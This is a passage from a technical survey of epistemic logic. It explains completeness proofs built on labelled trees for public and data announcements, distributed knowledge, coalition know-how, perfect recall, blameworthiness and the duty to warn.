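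The descriptions come from a finite closure, as in the static case, but the closure must now also include the formulas needed to handle updates. If it contains the left side of a reduction axiom, it also contains the right side. If it contains [φ]C_G ψ, it also contains [φ]ψ and K_a[φ]C_G ψ for every a in G. Each group has its own basic relation, so the descriptions form a finite pseudo-model.

The truth lemma needs a different induction because the right side of a reduction axiom can be longer than the left. For example, [φ]¬ψ becomes φ → ¬[φ]ψ. The proof uses a measure of complexity that counts the right side as simpler. For formulas of the form [φ]C_G ψ, which cannot be rewritten, it shows that the formula belongs to a description exactly when every chain for G through descriptions with φ contains [φ]ψ at each step.

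After the proof has dealt with the announcements, its last stage uses unravelling and folding to turn the pseudo-model into a tree whose group relations are intersections. No earlier stage uses the tree.

Validity in this logic is decidable and ExpTime-complete. One procedure starts with all sets of closure formulas that are locally coherent and respect the reduction axioms. It repeatedly removes any set with an unmet requirement, such as one that contains ¬D_G ψ when no remaining set accessible to G contains ¬ψ. A formula is satisfiable exactly when it belongs to a set that survives. The number of sets is at most exponential in the size of the closure, and each pass removes at least one.

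The group announcement formula [G]φ means that φ will be true whatever the members of G announce from what they know. A proof of it has to cover every possible announcement, so the system of Ågotnes and colleagues has rules with infinitely many premises. Because of these rules, a maximal set that contains ¬[G]φ must also contain ¬[ψ]φ for some announcement ψ that G could make.

### Resolution with common knowledge

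For resolution, too, common knowledge is the obstacle, though only for groups that partly overlap. Ågotnes and Wáng prove two reductions:

- If G and H have no members in common, R_G C_H φ ↔ C_H R_G φ.
- If H is contained in G, R_G C_H φ ↔ D_G R_G φ.

Suppose instead that a and b meet, and we want to know what is common knowledge between b and c afterwards. Agent b now has the relation of {a, b}, while c keeps its own. The relevant chains alternate between these two relations, and neither C nor D describes such chains.

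Ågotnes and Wáng therefore add an induction rule. For a single meeting of G, if η → E_H η and η → R_G ψ are provable, then so is η → R_G C_H ψ. For several meetings, they also need to know whose earlier information matters. They work backwards from the last meeting, starting with the group in question and adding all participants of any meeting that overlaps with the group collected so far. If a and b meet and then b and c meet, starting with {c} gives all three agents, but starting with {a} gives only {a, b}.

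Their truth lemma covers a series of meetings, so R_{G1}…R_{Gn} φ belongs to a description exactly when φ is true there after those meetings. They prove it for a finite pseudo-model, which they then unravel and fold.

Baltag and Smets, who consider this rule too weak, replace η → E_H η with η → D_{α(b)} η for every b in H, where α(b) is G if b attended the meeting and {b} otherwise. (In their versions of the rule for particular kinds of sharing, the premise uses the combined information of all of H. This must be a slip, because it would let us prove that b commonly knows things with c that b never learned.)

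The formula D_G p → R_G C_G p, which is valid by the second reduction, illustrates the difference. With the new rule, we take η to be D_G p. Positive introspection gives D_G p → D_G D_G p, and p is still true after the meeting, so the formula follows in one step. It does not follow in one step with the old rule, because any η that satisfies that rule's premises implies that p was already common knowledge before the meeting.

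However, D_G p → R_G C_G p can be derived indirectly. After the meeting, all members have the same relation, so if D_G p is true at that point, every member knows that it is. The reduction axioms prove this implication, and by the old rule, with a tautology as η, the implication is also common knowledge in G after the meeting. The ordinary induction axiom for common knowledge then gives the formula, because D_G p has the same truth value before and after the meeting. Other facts from before the meeting cannot be recovered from the relations after it. For instance, once a and b have met, their relations no longer show whether a already knew p or learned it from b.

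The objection therefore seems reasonable, but Baltag and Smets give no valid formula that the old system fails to prove, and they postpone the completeness proof for their own rule. Their other approach, which adds common distributed knowledge so that rewriting works again, is better supported because they sketch its proof. This approach also ends with a tree whose edges are labelled with groups. Since their language can compare what groups know, b may follow an edge labelled with any group that knows at least as much as b at that point, even if b is not a member.

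### Announcing data

*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* considers announcements of data. Each data variable has a value in each world, and two worlds are indistinguishable by a variable x if x has the same value in both. Formally, the variables play the role of agents. K_X φ means that anyone who knows the values of all variables in the set X would know φ, so it corresponds to distributed knowledge in a group X. [X]φ means that φ is true after someone publicly announces those values.

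The paper's example is a tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013, falsely reporting explosions at the White House. Ordinary public announcement logic cannot model the tweet as an announcement because it allows only true announcements. In the paper's logic, the announced variable t is the text of the tweet, and a separate part of the model specifies where t is trustworthy.

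| World | Explosions? | Tweet | Is t trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | about a wedding | yes |
| w2 (actual) | no | reports explosions | no |
| w3 | yes | reports explosions | yes |

After the tweet, readers cannot tell w2 from w3. Those who trust t disregard worlds where it is not trustworthy, which leaves only w3, so they believe that the economy is about to decline. This is true only at w3. Before the tweet, the same readers would have considered w1 and w3 possible and would not have expected to form this belief. The hackers, who knew the text in advance, also knew that trusting readers would form this belief.

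The general belief operator B_X^T φ is read as "if the variables in T are trusted, the data X lead to the belief that φ". It requires φ to be true at every world that agrees with the actual one on X and the announced data and where every variable in T is trustworthy. If there is no such world, the belief is inconsistent, and one has to change what one trusts. K_X is the special case where T is empty.

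#### Truth at a world and a set

The paper keeps track of what has become public by evaluating formulas at a pair (w, U), where w is a world and U is the set of variables announced so far.

- K_X φ is true at (w, U) when φ is true at (v, U) for every world v that agrees with w on all variables in X and U.
- [X]φ is true at (w, U) when φ is true at (w, U ∪ X).

Basic propositions may also depend on U. One of them could mean "nothing has been announced", which is true at U = ∅ and false afterwards. There is consequently no axiom [X]p ↔ p, and this is where rewriting stops. We can still move announcements past every other part of the language:

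- **Combination:** [X][Y]φ ↔ [X ∪ Y]φ.
- **Duality:** ¬[X]φ ↔ [X]¬φ. No condition is necessary, because data always have some value that can be announced.
- **Commutativity:** [Y]B_X^T φ ↔ B_{Y∪X}^T [Y]φ.

For knowledge, the last axiom becomes [Y]K_X φ ↔ K_{Y∪X}[Y]φ. Someone who has X after Y is announced has the same information as someone who had both X and Y before. At (w, U), both sides hold exactly when φ is true at (v, U ∪ Y) for every v that agrees with w on U, X and Y. Baltag and Smets have the same law for agents who tell everybody all they know, [!G]D_H φ ↔ D_{H∪G}[!G]φ, with the speakers G in place of the announced variables.

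### One tree for every set of announcements

The tree construction is the same as before, except that sets of data variables replace groups as labels and K_X replaces D_G. F(w) denotes the last set on the path w.

The usual truth lemma cannot be right here. A formula φ may be true at (w, ∅) and false at (w, {y}), yet F(w) is a single set, which either contains φ or does not. The lemma has to say which announcements φ is about:

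φ is true at (w, U) if and only if [U]φ is in F(w).

For basic propositions this holds by definition, because the paper defines p as true at (w, U) exactly when F(w) contains [U]p. The negation case follows from Duality. For an announcement, [X]ψ is true at (w, U) if ψ is true at (w, U ∪ X). By the induction hypothesis, [U ∪ X]ψ is then in F(w), and [U][X]ψ is also in F(w) by Combination.

For K_X ψ, suppose first that [U]K_X ψ is in F(w). Then K_{U∪X}[U]ψ is in F(w) by Commutativity. Let v be a state that agrees with w on all variables in U and X. Every edge on the route from w to v carries these variables, so K_{U∪X}[U]ψ is preserved from state to state along the route, as group knowledge is in the static tree. Hence [U]ψ is in F(v), and ψ is true at (v, U) by the induction hypothesis.

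Now suppose that [U]K_X ψ is not in F(w). We need a state v where ψ is false after U, and which someone with X cannot then rule out:

1. By Commutativity, K_{U∪X}[U]ψ is not in F(w).
2. Therefore, ¬[U]ψ is consistent with all the formulas χ for which K_{U∪X} χ is in F(w). Extend these formulas to a maximal consistent set F′.
3. Add a step from w to F′ with the label U ∪ X, and call the new state v.

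The label must contain X because v has to agree with w on the data the person already had, and U because the announced values are now available to everyone. If the label were only X, a person who had heard the announcement could tell v from w, and v would be useless as a counterexample.

To handle trust, each state in the tree also records a set of trustworthy variables. For B_X^T ψ, the new state gets the set T, and its description must contain B_Y^T χ → χ for all Y and χ. The axiom B_X^T(B_Y^T χ → χ) ensures that this is consistent. To complete the proof, we take an unprovable formula, start the tree from a maximal consistent set containing its negation, and evaluate the formula with U = ∅.

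The truth lemma for resolution has the same form, with a series of meetings in front of the formula. Resolution needs the prefix because of common knowledge, while this logic needs it because basic propositions can change. If they never changed, we could add [X]p ↔ p and rewrite all announcements away. The difficulty is milder in this logic because, once the announcements have reached the basic propositions, we could treat each [U]p as a new basic proposition and use completeness for the static logic of trust. The direct tree does much the same through its definition of when p is true, but without a separate translation.

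### An example with two bits

Let x and y be bits, and let p mean that they differ. Let 10 be the world where x is 1 and y is 0, and suppose it is the actual world. The truth of p does not depend on what anyone has announced.

| Data a person has | Worlds left at the start | Worlds left after y is public |
|---|---|---|
| none | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 10 |
| x | 10, 11 | 10 |
| y | 00, 10 | 00, 10 |
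| x and y | 10 | 10 |

Since p is true at 10 and false at 11 and 00, neither bit alone is enough to know p, so K_x p and K_y p are both false. After y is announced, knowing x is enough, so [y]K_x p is true. This is equivalent to K_{x,y}[y]p by Commutativity, as the last row confirms.

This is the four-world square again, with x in place of a and y in place of b. If p is the only basic proposition, there are just two descriptions, Γ for the worlds where p is true and Δ for the others. A step labelled {x} or {y} can lead from Γ to Δ, but a step labelled {x, y} leads only to another copy of Γ.

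Before the announcement, a person who knows x can follow every edge that carries x. One of these edges, labelled {x}, leads to Δ, where p is false, so the person does not know p. After the announcement, the person can follow only edges that carry both x and y. These all lead to copies of Γ, so K_x p is now true. The announcement changed which variables an edge must carry for the person to follow it, but left the states, edges and labels unchanged.

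A person with no data of their own still does not know p after the announcement. In the proof, U is {y} and X is empty, so the new edge is labelled {y} and leads to Δ. An edge with an empty label would not work, because the publicly known value of y would rule out the state at its far end.

Announcing y can reverse the beliefs even of someone who already knew y. At first, this person knows that x alone does not settle whether p is true. After the announcement, the person has learned nothing new about either bit but knows that x does settle it, because anyone who has x can now combine it with y. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* uses a similar model to prove that such reversals are possible even when basic propositions never change.

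We can check a formula in a given finite model without the tree. With n variables there are 2^n possible sets U, but we need only one of them for each part of a formula. For [y]K_x p, evaluated before any announcement, we calculate p and K_x p with U = {y}, then the whole formula with U = ∅. The paper uses this in an algorithm that runs in polynomial time even when the variables are part of the input.

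### Updates that need more than a larger set

Ordinary public announcements of formulas do not fit this method, because they delete worlds. Suppose one step labelled {x} leads from Γ to Δ and another leads from Δ to a copy of Γ. A person who knows only x cannot tell the two ends of this route apart. If p is true at Γ but false at Δ, announcing p deletes the middle state. The ends are still indistinguishable by x, but no edges connect them, so we can no longer read the relation off the tree. A variable that recorded whether p is true would avoid the problem, since announcing its value has the same effect on knowledge at a p-world as deleting the worlds where p is false. But the model would have to include that variable from the start.

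The set U is also the same for everyone. A meeting gives new information only to those who attend, so the construction would need a separate set for each agent, or the new labels described earlier. This extension is probably manageable as long as everyone knows who met whom. If the meeting is secret, outsiders must also consider it possible that no meeting took place, but the tree has no separate states for the two cases.

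The paper leaves announcements about trustworthiness to future work. Learning that t is trustworthy rules out worlds where it is not, so announcing this is more like announcing a formula than announcing a value.

Finally, U can only grow, and a data announcement never takes a variable away from anyone. *Epistemic Skills* (Liang and Wáng, 2025) also treats the loss of knowledge, modelled as "downskilling", a reduction in the abilities that agents use to tell worlds apart. In the two-bit example, a person who forgot x after y became public would again be unsure about p, as the first row of the table shows.

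## Labelled trees in logics of coalition strategy, know-how and blame

What players can achieve in a game depends on what they know. A coalition may have a winning strategy in every situation it considers possible and still not know how to win, because no single strategy wins in all of them. Whether it knows how to win depends on which situations its members can rule out by pooling what they know, so a logic of coalition strategy needs distributed knowledge.

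### Having a strategy and knowing how to use it

In the first example in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, an agent a comes to a fork in the road. A sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which. In state u the left road leads to prosperity, in state v the right one does, and a cannot tell u from v. In each state, a has a strategy for reaching prosperity, so a knows that such a strategy exists but does not know what it is.

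Now suppose the left road leads to prosperity in both states. Agent a still cannot tell u from v, but knows how to reach prosperity by going left. An agent can therefore know how to achieve a goal without knowing the actual state, as long as one strategy works in every state the agent cannot rule out.

To make this exact, the paper adds votes to a model of knowledge. At each state every agent casts a vote, and a mechanism specifies which states can come next for each combination of votes. There is always at least one, and there may be several. A strategy for a coalition G is a vote for each member. It guarantees φ at a state if φ is true at every state that can come next when the members vote this way, whatever the other agents do. At a state w, there are three claims to distinguish:

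- **G has a strategy**, written S_G φ: some strategy of G guarantees φ at w.
- **G knows that it has a strategy**, D_G S_G φ: at every state w′ with w ~G w′, some strategy of G guarantees φ, though not necessarily the same one each time.
- **G knows how**, H_G φ: a single strategy of G guarantees φ at every w′ with w ~G w′.

### A vote among three agents

In another example, agents a, b and c each vote L or R, and the majority decides what happens next, so any two of them can control the result. In some states p comes about if the majority votes L, and in others if it votes R.

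| State | Vote that achieves p | a cannot rule out | b cannot rule out | c cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | L | u, v | u, v, u′ | u |
| v | R | u, v | u, v, u′ | v, u′ |
| u′ | R | u′ | u, v, u′ | v, u′ |

Suppose the actual state is v. Agents a and b could achieve p by voting R, but together they cannot rule out u, where they would have to vote L. So {a, b} knows that it has a strategy but does not know how to achieve p. Agents b and c cannot rule out u′, but R is the right vote there too, so {b, c} knows how to achieve p.

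The two coalitions have the same number of votes and differ only in their information. Agent b cannot tell any of the three states apart and contributes only a vote. Agent c always knows which vote achieves p, but needs a second vote to win.

Some logics of strategy instead require the strategy to work in every state that any member considers possible. Under that definition, {b, c} would not know how to achieve p at v, because b cannot rule out u, where voting R fails. *Together We Know How to Achieve* accepts that different situations call for different notions. Two generals who communicate over an unreliable channel may need common knowledge before they can attack, while a panel of experts does best by combining what its members know. Using distributed knowledge does assume that the members can coordinate. Agent b cannot work out alone that R is the right vote, so c would have to tell b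 first, and the logic does not model that conversation.

### Axioms for strategies and know-how

D_G has the usual S5 axioms for distributed knowledge. The other axioms describe S_G and H_G and how they interact with knowledge. In the list below, F is a second coalition and ∅ is the empty coalition.

- **Strategic truth:** H_G φ → S_G φ. A coalition that knows how to achieve something has a strategy for it.
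- **Strategic negative introspection:** ¬H_G φ → D_G ¬H_G φ. A coalition that does not know how to achieve φ knows this about itself.
- **Cooperation:** S_G(φ → ψ) → (S_F φ → S_{G∪F} ψ), if G and F have no members in common. If G can ensure that φ implies ψ and F can ensure φ, they can ensure ψ together. The coalitions must not overlap because a shared member might have to vote in two ways at once. The same axiom holds with H in place of S.
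- **Epistemic determinicity:** H_G(φ → ψ) → (D_G S_∅ φ → H_G ψ).
- **Empty coalition:** D_∅ φ → H_∅ φ. What the empty coalition knows is true at every state, so it will still be true after the vote.
- **Nontermination:** ¬S_G ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. No coalition can achieve a contradiction, because there is always a next state.

Epistemic determinicity is the least obvious of these. S_∅ φ means that φ will be true after the vote no matter how anyone votes. If G knows that φ is unavoidable and knows how to ensure that φ implies ψ, the same strategy achieves ψ. This knowledge may be distributed. In one of the paper's examples, p is unavoidable at the actual state, but a and b each confuse that state with a different one where p is avoidable. Only the pair knows that p is unavoidable, so only the pair is sure to know how to achieve it.

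The axioms also prove that a coalition that knows how to achieve φ knows that it has a strategy:

1. H_G φ → D_G H_G φ follows from strategic negative introspection and the S5 axioms.
2. D_G H_G φ → D_G S_G φ follows from strategic truth, necessitation and distribution.
3. Together, these give H_G φ → D_G S_G φ.

The fork in the road shows that the converse fails.

Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina's epistemic coalition logic also combines knowledge with S_G. It places no knowledge requirement on strategies, and *Together We Know How to Achieve* points out that it therefore has no axioms connecting knowledge and strategies. It can express that the traveller has a strategy and knows this, but S and K alone cannot express that the traveller knows which road to take. In an extended version, Ågotnes and Alechina added a separate system for knowledge and know-how. *Together We Know How to Achieve*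 puts all three operators in one logic and replaces individual with distributed knowledge. The earlier axioms did not include epistemic determinicity.

### Playing a game on a tree

A canonical model with one state for each description would misrepresent know-how for the same reason that it misrepresents group knowledge. Suppose a and b play a game in the four-world square, where they achieve q exactly when both vote L at a world where p is true or both vote R at a world where p is false. At w1, a and b can together rule out all the other worlds, so they jointly know how to achieve q. If we merge v1 with v2 and w1 with w2, they can no longer tell, even together, whether p is true, and no strategy works in both cases.

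The completeness proof therefore uses the labelled tree for S5. The tree's edges represent only what agents can distinguish, so a vote can lead from one state to another even if no edge joins them.

A vote in this game is a pair consisting of a formula and a guess about the current state. A move from w to w′ is allowed if it respects two rules:

- If S_G φ is in tail(w), and all members of G vote for φ and guess w, then φ is in tail(w′).
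- If H_G φ is in tail(w), and all members of G vote for φ, then φ is in tail(w′), whatever they guess.

The guess represents what the coalition may not know. At a state whose description contains S_a p but not H_a p, agent a can secure p by voting for it and naming the right state, just as the traveller can reach prosperity by choosing the right road by luck.

These rules give coalitions at least the powers that the descriptions assign, and we also need to show that they give no others. Suppose S_G ψ is not in tail(w). Then, for every strategy of G, there must be a possible next state where ψ is false. Its description must contain ¬ψ and every formula that some part of G secures with its votes. These requirements are consistent. Each agent votes for only one formula, so groups that secure different formulas do not overlap, and by the cooperation axiom a contradiction would put S_G ψ in tail(w),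 contrary to assumption. The proof adds the new state to the tree by an edge labelled with the empty coalition.

#### Two descriptions in harmony

If H_G ψ is not in tail(w), the proof needs two new states for every strategy of G. The first, w′, is a state that G cannot tell from w. The second, w″, is a state that can follow w′ under this strategy and where ψ is false. We cannot complete the description of w′ before considering w″, because it might then contain S_∅ ψ. In that case ψ would be true in every state that can follow w′, and no suitable w″ could exist.

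*Together We Know How to Achieve* builds both descriptions at once. Two sets of formulas X and Y are in harmony if, for every conjunction χ of finitely many formulas in Y, X does not prove S_∅ ¬χ. That is, X does not imply that any such conjunction is bound to be false after the vote.

1. Let X contain every φ for which D_G φ is in tail(w). Let Y contain ¬ψ and every formula that some part of G knows how to achieve and votes for.
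2. These sets are in harmony. Otherwise G would know that some finite part of Y is bound to fail. By the cooperation axiom for H, G would also know how to ensure that, if this part fails, ψ is true. Epistemic determinicity would then give H_G ψ.
3. Go through all formulas one by one. For each φ, add ¬S_∅ φ to X or φ to Y, whichever preserves harmony. At least one of the two always does.
4. Extend X and Y to maximal consistent sets, which become the descriptions of w′ and w″.

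After the third step, anything that is unavoidable at w′ is true at w″.

The proof must also handle the case where some members of G happen to guess w′, since their votes might secure formulas that conflict with the description of w″. A coalition with n members can name at most n states, so the proof makes n + 1 copies of w′ by repeating the step labelled G and picks one that nobody has named. Redundant copies make the tree awkward for calculation, but they are useful here. The argument requires every coalition to be finite, which follows from the paper's assumption that there are only finitely many agents. The proof establishes strong completeness.

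### Agents who remember their past

In the logic above, an agent's knowledge depends only on the current state. Suppose the traveller a starts at an earlier state s, from which going left leads to u and going right leads to v. At s, a knows how to reach u. But on arrival a does not remember having gone left, so a cannot tell u from v and again does not know which road to take. H_a S_a p is therefore true at s, but H_a H_a p is false.

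If a could remember its earlier choice, it could tell u from v, and H_a H_a p would be true. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) evaluates formulas at histories instead of states. A history records each state so far and how everyone voted. An agent cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length and, at every stage, the agent cannot distinguish their states and casts the same vote in both. Agents do not see one another's votes.

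Their language has D_G and H_G but not S_G. To their surprise, perfect recall needs only one additional axiom:

H_F φ → H_F D_G φ, if F is contained in G and G is not empty.

If F knows how to achieve φ, it can do so in a way that lets G know afterwards that φ is true, because G remembers how the members of F voted. The axiom fails for agents without memory. Suppose q is true only at u. The traveller at s knows how to achieve q, but after arriving at u cannot tell u from v, and so does not know that q is true.

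The completeness proof uses the same tree of states, but a counterexample must now be a whole history instead of a single state. Suppose D_G φ is not in the description at the end of a history. A step labelled G leads to a new state where φ is false and which G cannot distinguish from the last state of the history. The new state must also end a history that G cannot distinguish from the original. Naumov and Tao construct this history backwards from the new state. For each earlier state in the original history, they find a state that G cannot distinguish from it and from which the same votes by G can lead to the state they have just found.

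The perfect recall axiom should ensure that such counterparts exist. If part of G secured ψ by its votes, then G knows ψ afterwards, so ψ is also true at the state where the new history continues. As printed, however, the transition rule guarantees only that ψ is true after the vote, while the proof uses the claim that G knows ψ. It seems this gap could be repaired by having each vote specify a coalition as well as a formula, and having a successful vote by F guarantee that every non-empty coalition containing F knows the formula afterwards.

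#### Plans with several steps

Even with perfect recall, H_G concerns only what a coalition can achieve with its next vote. Other logicians had already axiomatized single-agent know-how with multi-step plans. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) extends such plans to groups. A group plans using its distributed knowledge, and each step is an action that some subgroup can perform collectively.

The logic also allows groups to take actions that are not combinations of their members' individual actions. For instance, a committee can adopt a budget, although no member has that action. In the voting games above, by contrast, a coalition's strategy is always a list of individual votes.

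The completeness proof again uses a tree, where an agent cannot tell two states apart if they have a common ancestor from which every edge down to either state is labelled with that agent. This definition allows a different ancestor for each member of a group, but the proof needs one ancestor for all of them. The last common ancestor of the two states can be used for every member, because its paths down to the states are parts of the paths from any earlier common ancestor. Every edge on these paths is therefore labelled with the whole group, and group knowledge carries over as before.

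### Blame for what a coalition knew how to prevent

On a common view of moral responsibility, people are to blame for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao argue that when information is imperfect, people must also have known how to do so.

In their example, the brakes of a self-driving truck fail as it approaches an intersection. The driver of a car can avoid the truck either by accelerating or by slowing down, but which one works depends on the truck's speed, which the driver does not know.

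| Truck's speed | Car's action | Collision? |
|---|---|---|
| low | accelerates | no |
| low | slows down | yes |
| high | accelerates | yes |
| high | slows down | no |

The truck's speed is in fact low, the driver slows down, and the vehicles collide. The driver had a strategy to prevent this, but neither action would have worked at both speeds, so the driver did not know how to prevent it and is not to blame. If the car were self-driving and had received the truck's exact speed by radio, it would have known that it had to accelerate. It would then be to blame for the same collision.

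Naumov and Tao write B_G φ for "coalition G is blamable for φ". The formula holds if φ is true and G had a single strategy that would have prevented φ in every initial state that G could not distinguish from the actual one. Blame therefore depends on both the outcome and what G knew beforehand, so they evaluate the formula at a play, which consists of an initial state, everyone's actions and an outcome. D_G φ now means that G knew before anyone acted that φ would be true. G can be to blame for φ without knowing afterwards that φ is true, as a murderer is to blame for a death even without knowing that the victim died.

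Three axioms link blame with knowledge:

- **Knowledge of fairness:** B_G φ → D_G(φ → B_G φ). If G is to blame for φ, it knew beforehand that it would be to blame if φ came true.
- **Blame for known cause:** D_G(φ → ψ) → (B_G ψ → (φ → B_G φ)). If G knew that φ would imply ψ and is to blame for ψ, it is also to blame for φ if φ is true, because preventing ψ would have prevented φ.
- **Joint responsibility:** if G could not rule out being to blame for φ, and F could not rule out being to blame for ψ, then G∪F is to blame for "φ or ψ" if that is true. G and F must have no members in common.

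For example, suppose one coalition knew how to prevent a fire and another knew how to prevent a flood. Together they knew how to prevent both, so if either happens, they are jointly to blame for "a fire or a flood". The axiom mentions only what each coalition could not rule out because a coalition is not actually to blame for a fire that never started.

If a coalition G is to blame for φ, so is every coalition that contains G, even if the additional members had nothing to do with it. Naumov and Tao defend this by comparing it with the way people blame "millennials" for a trend without meaning every one of them. A definition of individual responsibility would need a further condition.

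#### Outcomes as nodes

In the tree for blame, the nodes are outcomes. If all the agents together cannot tell two outcomes apart, those outcomes belong to the same initial state, so an initial state is a set of nodes connected by edges that are all labelled with every agent. A coalition's relation between initial states comes directly from its relation between their outcomes.

An action in this game is a choice of formula to veto. If, according to the description of an outcome, G cannot rule out that it is to blame for ψ, and all members of G veto ψ, then ψ must be false at that outcome.

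Suppose a description contains φ but not B_G φ. For each strategy of G, the proof needs a play where φ is still true and whose initial state G cannot distinguish from the actual one. One new node, reached by an edge labelled G, provides both the outcome where φ is true and the initial state, because that outcome already belongs to an initial state. The proof therefore does not need two descriptions in harmony.

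### The duty to warn

One coalition may know how another could prevent harm. Naumov and Tao's *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* illustrates this with the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in October 1969 by Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley. Poddar had told a psychiatrist at the university clinic that he intended to murder her, and the psychiatrist had informed the campus police. Tarasoff's parents sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

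In a simplified model, Poddar's depression peaks in either October or November, and Tarasoff's parents can take her away for one of those months. She survives an attempted attack only if they choose the right month. The university knows which month is right, but the parents do not. The parents therefore have a strategy to save her but do not know what it is, while the university does.

B_G^F φ means that φ is true and G knew how F could have prevented it. F must have had one strategy that would have worked in every initial state that G could not rule out. In the example, the formula is true when G is the university and F is the parents, but false when G and F are both the parents. It is true when G and F are both Poddar, because he knew how he could prevent the killing. When G and F are the same, the formula expresses ordinary blame, so B_G φ is the same as B_G^G φ.

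The formula for "duty to warn" describes the knowledge that gives rise to such a duty, but not whether anyone fulfilled it. If the university had warned the parents and they had ignored the warning, the university would still have known how they could have prevented the death.

The axioms resemble those for blame, but the joint responsibility axiom now distinguishes between the coalitions that know and those that act. Only the acting coalitions must be disjoint, because the same person can contribute information to two plans but may be unable to carry out both.

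#### Marks on the edges

The veto from the logic of blame no longer suffices, because the acting coalition F need not know what to do. In the new game, a veto names a formula, a coalition G and an outcome. It takes effect only if G cannot tell the named outcome from the actual one. Naumov and Tao compare this to signing a ballot with a key that only G distributively knows.

The signatures complicate the proof. Suppose a description contains φ but not B_G^F φ. Then for each strategy of F, φ must be true in some outcome that G cannot tell from the original. But if F's vetoes name outcomes close to the new one in the tree, coalitions outside G might also be unable to tell those outcomes from the new one, and their vetoes could rule it out.

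To prevent this, every edge carries a mark as well as a coalition, and there are more marks than agents. Any outcome can therefore have several edges with the same coalition that lead to the same description, each with a different mark and its own subtree. Each agent names at most one outcome in its vetoes, so at least one of these subtrees contains none of the named outcomes. The proof places the new outcome at the top of that subtree.

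Every path from a named outcome to the new one then uses the edge labelled G. If a coalition cannot tell the two outcomes apart, the label on this edge includes all its members, so the coalition is contained in G. Therefore, only vetoes signed on behalf of G or a subset of G can take effect. The axioms ensure that these vetoes are consistent with φ, since otherwise G would have known how F could prevent φ.

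The construction for the logic of know-how repeated a step to place copies one below another, so that at least one copy was a state nobody had guessed. Here the copies are side by side, because the proof needs a whole subtree that contains none of the named outcomes. This version also works with infinitely many agents, since the set of marks can be as large as necessary.
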